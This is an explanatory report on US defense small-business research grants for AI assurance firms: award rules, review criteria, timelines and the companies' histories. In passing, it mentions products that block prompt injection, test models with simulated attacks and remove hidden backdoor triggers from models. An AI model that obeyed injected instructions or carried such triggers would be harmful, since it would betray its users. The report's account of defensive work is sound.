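Agencies must assess a firm's foreign investors, debts, licensing agreements, joint ventures and business relationships, as well as its patents, employees and cybersecurity. The bill's text in the Congressional Record (2026) lists all eight subjects. A startup may not know about all of its foreign backing, since venture funds often have foreign investors of their own. The National Academies also note that a fund can create a risk after the award, for example by pressing the company to sell in new foreign markets. A founder would do well to ask each investor about its backers before taking the money, when the investor has the most reason to answer.

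The hardest cases involve people with old foreign ties. *National Security Concerns Can Bar SBIR Awards* (National Law Review, 2026) describes *Kayhan Space Corp. v. United States*, a case about a Colorado company whose software helps spacecraft avoid collisions. The Air Force tentatively selected the company's 2023 proposal, then refused the award after a security review. Both founders were US citizens who had come from Iran in 2005 and 2006. They had studied at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, and one had worked for a company owned by a sanctioned Iranian bank. The company's disclosure form listed neither tie.

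Kayhan argued that connections about twenty years old, formed before the relevant sanctions, did not show a present risk. The court upheld the refusal. It found that the law set no time limit on the evidence and that the Air Force did not have to let the company respond before deciding. It also rejected the claim that the Air Force had blacklisted Kayhan, although the company said it had submitted nine proposals since the 2022 law without winning an award.

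The case arose under the older rules, and the 2026 law gives agencies more grounds to refuse applications. This matters for AI assurance because many machine-learning researchers in the United States studied abroad. An applicant who discloses an old post may still be refused, but omitting it gives reviewers a second reason for concern.

#### Whether a refused firm learns why

The 2026 law requires agencies to set up a process for telling a firm that they have refused it on security grounds, and why. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims says that refused applicants must receive written notice of the reason, but Wiley Rein, another law firm, warns that they may not always learn it. The statute supports Wiley Rein's reading, because an agency gives notice "as appropriate pursuant to the discretion of the Federal agency" and without compromising national security. Kayhan received a detailed explanation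 only after it filed a bid protest with GAO.

A refusal alone does not stop the firm from applying again in a later cycle, but the firm may have little idea what to change if the agency has withheld the reason.

### How reviewers judge proposals

A Defense Department proposal has seven parts. They cover the technical plan, the people, the costs and the plan for selling the result, along with any letters of support and the foreign disclosures. Unless a topic's instructions differ, reviewers apply three criteria, in descending order of importance:

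1. The soundness, technical merit and innovation of the approach, and its progress toward a solution.
2. The qualifications of the lead researcher, staff and consultants, including their ability to commercialize the result.
3. The potential for government or private-sector use, and the benefits that would follow.

The National Academies found that past performance does not seem to be a major factor in selection, which is unusual in defense contracting. AFWERX says that more than 1,500 companies first entered the defense sector through its program between fiscal years 2019 and 2024. Phase II reviewers give more weight to eventual use and also consider the Phase I results and the views of the technical point of contact.

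The National Academies' interviews with program managers show how much the process varies.

| | Air Force | Army | DARPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | At least three, from the Air Force and Space Force | At least three, preferably five, from a broad range of Army experts | No formal panel |
| What they judge | The three criteria plus defense need | The three criteria plus the Army's own subcriteria | The three criteria |
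| How they decide | Reviewers' scores are totaled | A panel discusses scores from reviewers and evaluation software | The program manager recommends, after consulting colleagues and with a deputy director's agreement |

Defense need means the product would solve a significant problem for the Air Force or Space Force. For conventional topics, the Air Force's reviewers can adjust the weight of each criterion. For open topics, program staff said the criteria had equal weight, but a 2025 call put defense need first, technical approach second and commercialization third. The call is the safer guide because it sets the terms of the competition.

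The Army bases 35 percent of a proposal's score on technical approach, 25 percent on commercial potential, 20 percent on programmatic potential and 15 percent on Army benefits. The National Academies list proposal quality at 2 percent, which brings the total to only 97, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. Even so, commercial potential counts for much more than a first-time applicant might expect from a military buyer.

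At DARPA, the program manager's judgment matters most. A startup applying there should read what the program manager has published and use the pre-release period to ask what result would change their mind. At the Air Force, a proposal has to make sense to three people, who may include an expert in aircraft software with little background in machine learning.

#### Common grounds for rejection

When a first-time applicant asked AFWERX for the most important thing to get right, it named the maximum duration, because exceeding it is the top ground for disqualification. A firm that proposes seven months of work under a six-month topic is disqualified before anyone scores its proposal.

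AFWERX does not accept more documents after the deadline and cannot reverse a disqualification for that solicitation. It warns that heavy traffic can slow the portal in the final hours. On open topics, a firm must use the Customer Memorandum template from that call and may submit only one memorandum. From fiscal year 2027, the Air Force also limits each firm to one proposal per topic.

Unsuccessful applicants can try again. AFWERX sends every applicant automated feedback with a rating in words and encourages firms to resubmit a technology to a new call that fits it.

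### A sample Phase I proposal

Suppose the Air Force publishes a conventional topic on testing image classifiers before units use them in new places. It offers up to $200,000 for six months. An invented startup has a tool that tests classifiers of aerial images, and its first draft includes this summary:

> Our AI-powered platform will help the Air Force trust computer vision. Over nine months, we will develop advanced testing methods and show that they significantly improve robustness. The Air Force will provide representative imagery. In Phase II, we will expand the platform to missions across the Department.

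The Air Force would disqualify this proposal because nine months exceeds the limit. Cutting it to six months would not be enough. The draft names no user and puts no number on "significantly", so no result could prove the firm wrong. It also fails to distinguish testing a model from improving it. The plan depends on images that the Air Force has not offered, and no particular office would have a reason to buy the finished product.

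A repaired version might read:

> The user is the engineer who approves new versions of a squadron's vehicle classifier. The engineer now tests each version on clear desert images and cannot tell how accurate it will be over snow. Our tool adds simulated snow, haze or low sunlight to the desert images, runs the classifier on them, and predicts its accuracy in the real conditions. In Phase I, we will test whether those predictions are accurate enough to guide the engineer's decision. We will make 12 predictions, one for each of four classifiers in three conditions, and send them to the technical point of contact before we measure the results. The tool passes if at least 10 predictions fall within five percentage points of the accuracy we measure on real images, and if its average error is less than half the error from assuming that desert accuracy stays the same. We will train the classifiers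 ourselves and use public aerial images licensed for commercial work, so Phase I needs no government data. An American contractor will label 1,000 real images for each condition. In month 4, we will agree with the squadron on how to run Phase II tests on its own footage, using government computers. In Phase II, the office that maintains the classifier will run our tool on three real updates, and we will apply the same pass mark. That office is the intended buyer. Our first commercial market is insurers that inspect roofs from aerial photographs.

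The engineer and the maintenance office show a defense need, and the insurers show commercial potential. Sending the predictions in advance prevents the firm from adjusting its simulated snow until the numbers match.

The pass mark determines how many images the firm needs. If a classifier is right 80 percent of the time, the 95 percent margin of error on its measured accuracy is about 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), where n is the number of images. With 100 images, the margin is nearly 8 percentage points, which is too wide to judge a 5-point target. With 1,000, it is about 2.5 points. The formula assumes independent images, so the firm should draw them from many flights instead of taking 1,000 frames from one video.

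The schedule could allow two months for building the simulations, two for making the predictions, one for measuring real accuracy, and one for the report and demonstration. If the budget were $195,000 and the labeling cost $30,000, the contractor would do about 15 percent of the work, well below the one-third that an SBIR firm may contract out in Phase I.

Under the repaired plan, a tool that passes Phase I could still fail in Phase II, because public images may be sharper than the squadron's footage. The firm should admit this risk in the proposal, partly because a reviewer is likely to notice it anyway. But the plan lets the firm start work without waiting for military data, and makes the project less likely to need the stricter cybersecurity level from the beginning.

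### Whether a bid is worth its cost

The chance of winning is hard to estimate from AFWERX's figures. AFWERX makes 1,200 to 1,800 awards a year and reports 10,000 to 12,000 proposals for "the last 2 Fiscal Years", which could mean each year or both combined. The success rate is 10 to 18 percent if the proposal count is yearly, and higher if it covers both years.

The annual reading seems more likely, because a range suits two yearly counts better than a single total. Also, the whole Defense Department received about 16,000 proposals in fiscal year 2023. If the range were a two-year total, the Air Force would have received only about a third of that number, which would be low for a service with nearly half of the department's SBIR and STTR money and a history of crowded open topics. GAO's count of 28,000 proposals at five agencies over two years fits either reading, so the question remains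 open.

The table shows both possibilities for a $200,000 Phase I award, assuming a proposal takes 120 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, or $12,000.

| Reading of AFWERX's figure | Proposals per year | Chance of winning | Chance × award | After proposal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual count | 10,000–12,000 | 10–18% | $20,000–$36,000 | $8,000–$24,000 |
| Two-year total | 5,000–6,000 | 20–36% | $40,000–$72,000 | $28,000–$60,000 |

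Even the lowest rate may be slightly too high. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 1,049 contracts worth $1.4 billion in fiscal year 2025. With 10,000 to 12,000 proposals, that would be a success rate of about 9 or 10 percent. The average contract was worth about $1.3 million, but that figure is unsuitable for a new applicant's calculation because it mixes small Phase I awards with much larger ones. All these rates combine different phases and topics, and the odds on one topic depend on how many firms apply and how many awards the office can fund.

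The last column makes bidding look better than it is, because the firm has to spend most of an award on the promised work. With a 7 percent profit, a $200,000 award would leave $14,000. Even a 36 percent chance of that is worth only about $5,000, less than half the cost of the proposal, so a firm that bids only for the profit should expect to lose money.

A bid is worth more if the award pays for development that the firm would have done anyway. With a 10 percent chance of winning, the bid breaks even when 60 percent of the award goes to such work. With an 18 percent chance, it breaks even at a third. The classifier firm might easily reach that share if insurers want the same tool, but a firm that has to build something only the Air Force could use probably would not. Under AFWERX's earlier open topics, a $75,000 Phase I award with a 10 percent chance of winning had an expected value of $7,500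 before costs, so the bid made sense only for what the award might lead to.

A Phase I award may lead to a Phase II award. If 40 percent of Phase I winners went on to receive $2 million, a bidder with a 10 percent chance in Phase I would have a 4 percent chance of winning both. That adds $80,000 in expected revenue, four times the expected revenue from Phase I, though the firm would also have to pay for a second proposal. The 40 percent is an assumption, and it would be too high for a project that no agency office supports.

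A later bid should also cost less, because the company will already have its registrations, its foreign disclosures and much of its technical text. If a resubmission costs $5,000 instead of $12,000 and has a 10 percent chance of winning, it breaks even when only a quarter of the $200,000 award pays for work the firm already wanted to do.

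## How long an award takes and what the wait costs

A firm has to keep paying its staff while the agency decides on its proposal. A firm that starts with Phase I waits at least twice, once before each award.

### The official time limits

Most agencies have 90 days from a call's closing date to tell applicants whether they have won, and 180 days to sign the award. The Small Business Act requires the 90-day notice. It sets no time for signing, so the 180 days is only a recommendation from the Small Business Administration, according to GAO's *Many Agencies' Award Issuances Are Not Timely* (2020). NIH and NSF, which rely on outside reviewers, have a year to notify applicants and 15 months to sign.

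In a 2018 law, Congress required the Defense Department to run a pilot program to bring several waits, including the gap between Phase I and Phase II, as close to 90 days as possible. Officials replied that contracting practices differed too much across the department's agencies for a single program. By June 2025 the department had instead halved its solicitation instructions, recommended simpler contracts and spread its calls for proposals over the year. GAO accepted these steps as a pilot.

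The 2026 law sets a 90-day limit for signing contracts, but only for Strategic Breakthrough Awards, according to Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). The law also directs agencies to develop model contracts for all three phases as far as they can. Only the model contracts would benefit a startup seeking its first award.

### What causes delay at each step

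Selection can be slow because agencies often depend on reviewers who have other jobs. Navy officials said in GAO's *Many Agencies Took Longer to Issue Small Business Awards than Recommended* (2019) that the availability of reviewers was the biggest variable in their process. The Navy gives its reviewers deadlines, but their regular duties can come first. Selection also takes longer when a topic is popular, because the agency has to review every proposal that meets the minimum requirements.

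A selection notice does not commit the agency to pay. A contracting officer still has to agree on terms with the firm, and Army officials told GAO that small STTR awards received less priority than larger contracts. The Defense Logistics Agency's rules gave contracting officers at least 90 days after selection, which used up the rest of the 180 days if the notice came on day 90.

The wait also depends on the type of contract. In fiscal years 2016 to 2018, fixed-price awards took an average of 152 days, while cost-reimbursement awards, which pay the firm's costs, took 231. Before signing a cost-reimbursement contract, officials must check that the firm's accounting system can track costs, which DARPA said could add 45 days or more.

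Firms cause some of the delay themselves. New contractors may be slow to send certifications or answer questions. The Defense Health Agency said some small companies had nobody on site with authority to sign, which could add from a day to several weeks.

Foreign-risk checks add another step. GAO's detailed timing data may understate today's waits because they end in fiscal year 2021, before Congress required these checks.

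Congress often starts a fiscal year by funding agencies through a continuing resolution, a temporary measure that lasts until it passes a full budget. Until then, agencies may not know how much they can spend on SBIR, which can delay awards. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency could not make awards until mid-May in 2021 for this reason, according to GAO's *Reporting on Award Timeliness Could Be Enhanced* (2022). At NASA, a late budget has occasionally helped applicants, because the agency returned to proposals it had rejected once it found it had more money than expected.

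GAO measures the wait up to the date the parties sign the award or, if that date is missing, the date work begins, but the firm may have to wait longer to be paid. A cost-reimbursement contract pays for costs the firm has already incurred, and a fixed-price contract may tie payment to finished work. Under DARPA's 2026 topic on AI agents in a market, the first report was due in month 2, so a winner would probably have to cover at least two months of salaries before it was paid.

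### How often agencies are late

The Defense Department signed 65 percent of its awards within the 180-day guideline from fiscal year 2016 through 2021, compared with 85 percent at civilian agencies with the same guideline. Across the government, late awards in fiscal years 2016 through 2018 were late by an average of 76 days.

In fiscal year 2020, 20 of the 29 agencies and offices that make awards signed fewer than 90 percent of their awards on time, according to GAO's *Agencies Should Further Improve Award Timeliness* (2021). The table gives that year's figures for five agencies an AI assurance firm might approach, except in the last column, which covers fiscal years 2019 and 2020.

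| Agency | Median days from close to selection notice | Median days from close to signed award | Awards signed on time | Median months from end of Phase I to start of Phase II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 28 | 56 | 85% | 4 |
| Navy | 57 | 107 | 85% | 1 |
| DARPA | 41 | 129 | 82% | 2 |
| Army, SBIR only | 85 | 214 | 29% | Less than 1 |
| NSF | 165 | 165 | 100% | 8 |

NSF's perfect score reflects its 15-month guideline. Its typical award took nearly three times as long as the Air Force's.

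The Air Force's median wait of 56 days is probably too optimistic for a firm applying now. The average wait was 105 days, so a minority of firms waited far longer. The median also dates from a year when many awards came through the faster open topics, which AFWERX is now cutting back.

Phase II awards tend to be slower. In fiscal year 2021, federal agencies signed 90 percent of Phase I awards on time but 69 percent of Phase II awards. Contract type may explain part of the difference, since most cost-reimbursement contracts were for Phase II and agencies signed fewer than half of those contracts on time.

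#### More recent evidence

The Air Force, Army, Navy and DARPA all missed the guideline again in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, according to GAO's updates on its 2021 recommendations. GAO usually counts an agency as missing the guideline if it signs fewer than 90 percent of its awards on time, so an agency could have improved a good deal and still missed it.

An agency can fix its delays. The Defense Logistics Agency signed only 28 percent of its awards on time in fiscal year 2018, then limited its reviews to 30 days and reached 95 percent in 2023. Its program is small, however, with 60 awards in fiscal year 2020 compared with the Air Force's 1,922.

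GAO's 2020 study found that agencies with contracting officers dedicated to SBIR and STTR were about 20 percentage points more likely to sign awards on time. GAO warned that this did not prove cause and effect, and the Army still missed the guideline in 2023 after opening a central contracting office for most of its SBIR awards in March 2022.

The Air Force told GAO in 2025 that a new tracking system had greatly improved one of its 2024 award cycles. In January 2026 it said the lapse in the programs had disrupted its monitoring, and it moved its target for completing the improvements to May 2030.

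Public figures on later years are scarce, partly because the Small Business Administration publishes its annual reports late. But its award database now includes the closing and notification dates needed to calculate delays, according to GAO. A firm can use these dates to check the record of the office it plans to approach.

### The gap between Phase I and Phase II

A firm should ask about both the wait for a first award and the gap between Phase I and Phase II, because a fast first award doesn't guarantee a fast route to a prototype. The Army took nearly four times as long as the Air Force to sign awards, but its Phase II work typically began six days after Phase I ended. Adding the median wait and the median gap gives about seven months for the Army and about six for the Air Force. These totals are rough, because they are sums of medians and the award times mix both phases.

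The gap figures also leave out firms that never received a Phase II award. In 2021 the Air Force identified 365 cases from the previous five fiscal years in which it had left firms waiting:

- In 258 cases, it had not invited a Phase I winner to submit a Phase II proposal.
- In 73, it had not answered a Phase II proposal.
- In 34, it had selected a firm for an award and later said that it had no money.

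Officials blamed the rapid move to open topics, which left offices unsure who was responsible and how much each could spend. A few firms told GAO they had waited more than a year for an answer. The Air Force reported that it had cleared the backlog by the end of 2022.

AFWERX has since stopped issuing "Selectable, not Funded" notices, according to its April 2026 answers to applicants. Such a notice must have been hard to plan around, because the firm learned that its proposal was good enough but had no promise of money.

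### What AFWERX's estimate means for AI topics

AFWERX issues most awards within three to nine months, according to an April 2026 announcement by Clouse. Clouse doesn't say when that period starts or how many awards "most" covers. If it starts at the closing date, nine months is about three months longer than the 180-day guideline. The estimate also predates any awards from calls issued under the 2026 law.

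The dates of individual AI topics allow only a partial check:

- **Runtime Assured Autonomy** closed on 3 June 2026. The Air Force had until 1 September to notify applicants, and the guideline for signing awards passed on 30 November. On AFWERX's estimate, awards could come as late as March 2027.
- **DARPA's market of AI agents** closed in October 2026. Counting from 21 October, DARPA has until 19 January 2027 to notify applicants, and the signing guideline falls on 19 April.
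- **Adaptive and Intelligent Space**, a Space Force STTR topic, had an estimated award date of August 2026. If it closed in June with the first topics after the lapse, the estimate implied a wait of two to three months. If it closed before the lapse, the wait would have been at least ten.
- **ResilienX's award** for monitoring AI models in drones came on 30 June 2026. If the company applied before the lapse, it waited at least nine months.

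A competition can add time before the official measure of award time begins. The Army's 2024 contest for AI testing tools added about five months.

### The 2025–26 lapse

The lapse lasted 195 days. On 3 March 2026, the Senate passed a bill to end it. The House passed the bill on 17 March, and the president signed it almost four weeks later.

Existing awards continued, but agencies stopped issuing calls for proposals and suspended the selection and funding of new awards, according to the Congressional Research Service. Phase III also continued because it does not use SBIR money.

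| Position when the lapse began | Effect |
|---|---|
| Looking for a topic | No new calls until April 2026 |
| Waiting for a decision | Selection suspended |
| Selected, but without a signed contract | No new funding, and no guarantee of an award afterward |
| Working under Phase I | Work continued, but a new Phase II award could not follow until the programs resumed |
| Working under Phase II | Work continued |
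| Selling to an agency under Phase III | Sales could continue if the agency had other money |

The new law did not guarantee an award to every firm that had been selected. When applicants asked about projects chosen in 2025 but never signed, AFWERX said the outcome would depend heavily on its budget and on whether the office behind the topic still needed the technology. A firm could therefore win a competition, wait through the lapse, and lose the award because the office no longer needed its technology.

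#### Less money for 2026

The 2026 SBIR budget is prorated under Section 8151 of the defense appropriations act, so the programs have only part of a normal year's money. In April, AFWERX did not yet know how large the cut would be.

One possible way to calculate the reduction is to count the days on which the programs were authorized. There were 171 from 13 April to the end of the fiscal year, or 47 percent of the year. AFWERX awarded contracts worth $1.37 billion in fiscal year 2025, and 47 percent of that is about $640 million. This figure is only an illustration, since Congress or the department may have used a different method.

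AFWERX's move to larger awards would further reduce the number of winners, so a firm applying in 2026 may have faced worse odds than AFWERX's past figures suggest.

Agencies can carry SBIR and STTR money left over from fiscal year 2026 into 2027, according to Crowell & Moring. This gives them more time to review proposals without losing the funds. The carryover does not replace money that the proration removed, and it came too late to help a startup that had already laid off its engineers.

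### What the wait costs: a hypothetical firm

Suppose a startup with five or six employees spends $80,000 a month and has no income apart from SBIR awards. It applies for a three-month, $75,000 Phase I award, like those under AFWERX's earlier open topics. It waits three to nine months for that award, completes the work, and then waits another three to nine months for Phase II.

Phase II would start 9 to 21 months after the first call closed. By then, the firm would have spent $720,000 to $1.68 million. The Phase I award would have paid for less than one month of that spending.

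The table compares this route with Direct to Phase II and with a conventional topic that pays $200,000 for a six-month Phase I. It uses the same range for each wait in all three.

| Route | Months until Phase II starts | Total spending | Phase I income | Amount the firm must find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open topic | 9–21 | $720,000–$1.68 million | $75,000 | $645,000–$1.605 million |
| Conventional topic | 12–24 | $960,000–$1.92 million | $200,000 | $760,000–$1.72 million |
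| Direct to Phase II | 3–9 | $240,000–$720,000 | None | $240,000–$720,000 |

Going directly to Phase II saves the firm 6 to 12 months compared with the open topic. Even without the Phase I payment, the firm needs $405,000 to $885,000 less. Companies that already have evidence of feasibility therefore have a strong reason to look first for topics that allow this, but a company that would need a year of unpaid work to produce the evidence gains much less.

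The shortest case would not have been unusual in the past. At the Air Force's median times from around 2020, a firm would have waited about two months for its first award, worked for three and waited another four, for a total of nine months. The longest case doesn't include a lapse. A 195-day lapse would cost the same firm about $510,000 more.

These totals leave out the seven weeks between a topic's release and its closing date, and the wait for the first Phase II payment. They also overstate the cost of the SBIR process, because the firm would have paid many of these salaries anyway. They measure how much money the firm needs from other sources to survive until Phase II.

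If the firm has $1 million in the bank, that and the Phase I payment will keep it operating for a little over 13 months. Phase I takes three of those months, which leaves time for two waits of about five months each. If each wait took six months, the firm would run out of money before Phase II began.

If a firm earned $60,000 a month from commercial sales, its monthly loss would fall to $20,000, and the open-topic route would cost it $180,000 to $420,000 before the Phase I payment.

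### How firms get through it

GAO asked 84 companies that had received late notices or awards in fiscal year 2019 how the delays affected them, and 44 replied. Many described harm such as delayed projects, difficulty hiring or keeping staff, and a need to find other funding. A few had laid off staff or cut their hours. GAO did not choose the companies to represent all applicants, so the replies can't be used to estimate how common these harms are.

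One common response to the wait was to move employees to other projects. This is easier for a company with several contracts than for a startup with a single product. The startup may instead have to rely on commercial customers, investors or founders who take less pay. It should arrange this money before it applies, since an investor may offer worse terms to a company with two months of cash left.

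Some agencies let a firm submit its Phase II proposal before Phase I ends. In the hypothetical, submitting one month early could save $80,000 if the agency starts its review at once. But a three-month project has few results to report after two months, so a firm submitting early should schedule its most persuasive test first.

The Energy Department's research agency, ARPA-E, negotiates both phases together. One winner began its second phase the day its first ended. But the first agreement takes longer to negotiate, with a median of 205 days in fiscal year 2020.

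A firm can also avoid adding to the delay by naming someone who is always available to sign and asking early whether the contract will be fixed-price. If the agency insists on cost reimbursement, the firm should prepare its accounting system before being selected. A 45-day accounting review would cost the hypothetical firm nearly $120,000 in salaries and other expenses.

A firm can avoid the wait for Phase II if a government office has its own money for a Phase III purchase after Phase I alone. Few startups will find a buyer based on a three-month study, but a firm whose customer has urgent needs and available funds should ask.

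### Why delay matters more for AI

The model an AI assurance company tests will often change within two years, whereas a company developing a new aircraft coating can usually expect the aircraft to stay much the same. In the drone example, the squadron might replace its vehicle classifier while the firm waits for Phase II. The new model could fail in different conditions or come with its supplier's own monitoring tool.

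The firm's Phase I results would then lose some of their value. A 90 percent success rate at predicting the old model's errors is weak evidence that the firm can predict the new model's, so it may have to spend the first months of Phase II repeating the test with money it had set aside for the prototype. The office behind the topic may also have changed its requirements, a risk AFWERX also described for the unsigned projects of 2025.

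How much the wait matters depends on the product. A defense designed around the inner workings of one model can become obsolete quickly. A tool that needs only a model's inputs and outputs should adapt more easily, and frequent model updates can increase demand for it because the customer has to test each new version.

In its proposal, a firm can promise to test whichever model is in use when work begins, rather than a named version, with the same measurements and pass mark. It can also reserve time to repeat the Phase I test on that model. The classifier startup could keep its labeled snow and haze images and repeat the test in a few days, whereas a firm that had built its whole test around one model might have to start over.

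## What AI assurance firms have won and what followed

AI assurance firms have won SBIR and STTR awards since at least 2019, in amounts from about $50,000 to $3.25 million. CalypsoAI and HiddenLayer have the best-documented histories. CalypsoAI sold for $180 million in 2025, and HiddenLayer has raised about $156 million from investors, but neither appears to have announced a Phase III contract. Jaxon, a Boston company that builds guardrails for language models, has announced one worth $1.54 million.

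### CalypsoAI

CalypsoAI was founded in 2018, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 boosts AI security capabilities with acquisition of CalypsoAI* (2025). It started by testing AI models for national security agencies and won its first two federal awards within a month of each other.

The Navy paid CalypsoAI $149,855 for a five-month Phase I project that began on 21 November 2019. The company was to study how the Navy could certify a model before deploying it, by checking whether the model did what its developer claimed and how well it withstood attacks and errors. Inknowvation's *Trusted (Certified) AI* lists no Phase II for this project. According to HigherGov's *N6833520G1039*, the Navy also had a five-year ordering agreement through which it could have bought more work from the company, but it never committed more than the original $149,855.

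Phase I of the Air Force project began on 12 December 2019 and paid $49,983. CalypsoAI proposed to test models with or without access to their inner workings, find their weaknesses, and generate attacks automatically so that the Air Force could keep testing models already in use. Phase II began on 14 August 2020 and paid $3.25 million over 17 months, bringing the total to $3,299,983, according to Inknowvation's *Secure AI*.

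In Phase II, the company promised to adapt its main product, Vespr, to the Air Force's procedures and security rules while trying it out with users. It would also build reports to help senior leaders follow the testing and deployment of AI across the service. The award was more than three times the size of a typical Defense Department Phase II award and exceeded even the 2024 ceiling of about $2.1 million, so the Air Force probably used a waiver or added money from another source.

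A second Air Force project started with a $49,589 Phase I in November 2021. It addressed a common problem in government, where people who use AI buy models from outside vendors and have little idea how well the models work. Phase II ran from July 2022 to October 2023 and paid $735,253, according to Inknowvation's *Improved Accuracy and Speed for GEOINT Missions*. CalypsoAI worked with the National Air and Space Intelligence Center, which analyzes foreign air and space threats, on ways to measure how well models interpret radar images. The center had a use for this work because radar was producing more data than analysts could handle without machine learning, according to Intelligence Community News' *CalypsoAI starts work with NASIC*.

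The five awards came to about $4.23 million. Inknowvation's profile *Calypso AI Corporation*, last edited in November 2021, puts the company's revenue between $2.5 million and $5 million. The large Phase II award was worth about $2.3 million a year, so the Air Force may have supplied between just under half and nearly all of that revenue.

Private money soon became more important. Paladin Capital Group, a venture firm that specializes in security, first invested in March 2020, according to its *Calypso AI*. By then CalypsoAI had won both of its 2019 awards but had not yet started Phase II. Paladin eventually invested more than $27 million, according to Paladin Capital Group (2025), out of the $43.2 million CalypsoAI raised in total. The company raised about ten dollars from investors for every dollar of SBIR money.

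On 11 September 2025, the software company F5 announced that it would buy CalypsoAI for $180 million, more than four times what the startup had raised, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025). F5 had revenue of $780 million in its latest quarter and did not expect the purchase to change its revenue materially, according to CalypsoAI. CalypsoAI's sales were therefore probably modest, and F5 seems to have paid mainly for its technology and people.

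The technology had also changed. According to SecurityWeek, by 2025 CalypsoAI was selling protection for generative AI in live use. Its product blocked prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads, and stopped models from leaking sensitive data. The Air Force had paid mostly for tests of models before and during deployment. Some of that work on attacks may have carried over, but the sale is not evidence that the Air Force's version of Vespr came into lasting use there.

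### HiddenLayer

HiddenLayer's founders started the company in March 2022. Its software scans AI models for tampering, tests them with simulated attacks, and monitors them for real attacks once they are in use.

HiddenLayer began a $1.25 million Direct to Phase II project for AFWERX on 22 September 2023, according to the company (HiddenLayer, 2023). It would apply its security platform to specific Air Force situations and detect threats to the models used in them. The same month, it raised $50 million in a round led by Moore Strategic Ventures and Microsoft's venture fund, M12. The Air Force award was therefore a useful first government project for a company that already had plenty of money.

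A $1.8 million STTR Phase II award followed on 9 February 2024, with the University at Buffalo as research partner (HiddenLayer, 2024). The project covered new methods of attacking AI and ways to detect and respond to them. The principal investigator, Siwei Lyu, is a computer scientist, and the other three faculty members on the project work in the School of Management, according to *UB faculty part of partnership to accelerate AI security* (Manne, 2024). The university had to do at least 30 percent of the work, which would be about $540,000 if the Air Force measured the share in dollars.

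HiddenLayer called the 2023 award its second under SBIR. The first was probably worth about $74,000. Sweetspot's *HIDDENLAYER INC* reports that the Air Force had committed $3,124,359 to the company through three awards by May 2026. The two announced awards account for all but $74,359, which is just under AFWERX's $75,000 limit for an open-topic Phase I. That money may have paid for the Phase I that led to the university project, since STTR firms could not yet skip that phase.

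The company has since collected several federal listings and partnerships:

- In July 2025, it listed its product in Amazon's online marketplace for US intelligence agencies, according to HiddenLayer (2025).
- In December 2025, it won a place on SHIELD, a Missile Defense Agency contract with a $151 billion ceiling, according to HiddenLayer (2025).
- In June 2026, it became "Awardable" in the Pentagon's Tradewinds marketplace, according to HiddenLayer (2026).
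- In August 2026, it joined Prometheus, an Energy Department project on AI for nuclear power, according to HiddenLayer.

The Energy Department plans to spend $60 million on Prometheus over three years, if Congress provides the money. Four national laboratories, several universities and more than 20 companies will share it, and HiddenLayer has not announced its portion.

Commercial sales have grown much faster than these federal awards. HiddenLayer raised another $100 million on 2 September 2026 and reported more than 50 new customers over the previous year, including banks, airlines, drug companies and US defense and intelligence customers (HiddenLayer, 2026). HiddenLayer's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, had grown more than tenfold to tens of millions of dollars, according to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys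 bags $27M* (2026), which is several times the total Air Force funding on record.

HiddenLayer's government revenue may be higher than the public total, because classified contracts and sales through resellers may not appear under its name. The company also reported about $190,000 in lobbying through early 2026, including work on defense and homeland security appropriations, according to Congress.wiki. Few startups relying on a $75,000 Phase I award could afford to spend that much on lobbying.

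### Other firms that reached a prototype or a sale

**Jaxon** began with a $49,999 Air Force Phase I award in April 2021. The project's Phase I and Phase II awards totaled $799,917, according to Inknowvation's *Jaxon + AutoSpec for GAMECHANGER*. Jaxon described AutoSpec as a tool to automate the building of AI systems, so these awards were not mainly for assurance.

In December 2025, the company announced its $1.54 million Phase III contract with a Space Force laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. The lab wanted operators to be able to query missile-warning data in ordinary language and have software draft their situation reports. Most of the work is adding language models safely, with guardrails that keep them within Space Force guidance and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, according to Jaxon (2025).

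Jaxon's contract is the clearest case of a Phase III contract for assurance work. It is not a large operational sale, since Jaxon is delivering a prototype for developers to test before the software moves into regular use. The contract came more than four and a half years after the first Phase I began. Jaxon's announcement does not identify the earlier award that the contract builds on.

**Arize AI** announced a Direct to Phase II award of about $1.2 million in August 2025. Over 12 months, the company would help the Air Force evaluate NIPRGPT, a prototype chatbot that staff could use with sensitive unclassified information. Arize's software would write prompts automatically and score the chatbot's answers for quality, safety, efficiency and compliance, according to Intelligence Community News' *Arize AI earns AFWERX direct-to-Phase II SBIR contract*. The Air Force also planned to use the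 results in later policy and purchasing decisions, which gave Arize a chance to influence demand for its kind of product, although the award did not promise a sale.

Striveworks announced its Army Phase II award on 8 January 2026, almost 20 months after the entry deadline for the prize competition that led to it. The company would build its testing service further into Army systems so that units could compare models and find hidden weaknesses. Intelligence Community News reported that the company's wider AI platform was already supporting the Army's Next Generation Command and Control program. So Striveworks was using SBIR to extend an existing relationship with the Army, which is much easier than finding a first military customer.

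### Feasibility studies, and projects that stopped there

Several firms have won only a Phase I for their assurance product, some of them too recently to tell whether a Phase II will follow. ResilienX, which won its AFWERX award on 30 June 2026, is testing software that tracks the health of models in drones. When a result looks doubtful, the software gives the operator a plain-language explanation, according to Unmanned Systems Technology. If the project followed the usual three-month schedule for an open topic, it ended around the start of October. If the gap between phases then matches the Air Force's past median of four months, a Phase II would begin in early 2027.

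NIST made 18 Phase I awards in fiscal year 2025, and at least two were for AI assurance. NIST's *Phase I & Phase II Awards for Fiscal Year 2025* lists $106,412 for ObjectSecurity to help developers and users understand what influences an AI system's output and prevent harmful content. It also lists $99,916 for AIVault for a kind of antivirus program for generative AI, which would remove hidden triggers from a trained model by changing its parameters, without retraining it.

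ObjectSecurity has more federal experience than a typical newcomer. The company says it has worked for federal agencies for more than 20 years (ObjectSecurity, 2025) and won a Navy STTR award in 2020 for identifying trusted sensors (ObjectSecurity, 2020). NIST also awarded it $399,909 in fiscal year 2025 for a Phase II project that scores manufacturers' cybersecurity. That project is separate from the AI work, so it should not count as a Phase II for the assurance product.

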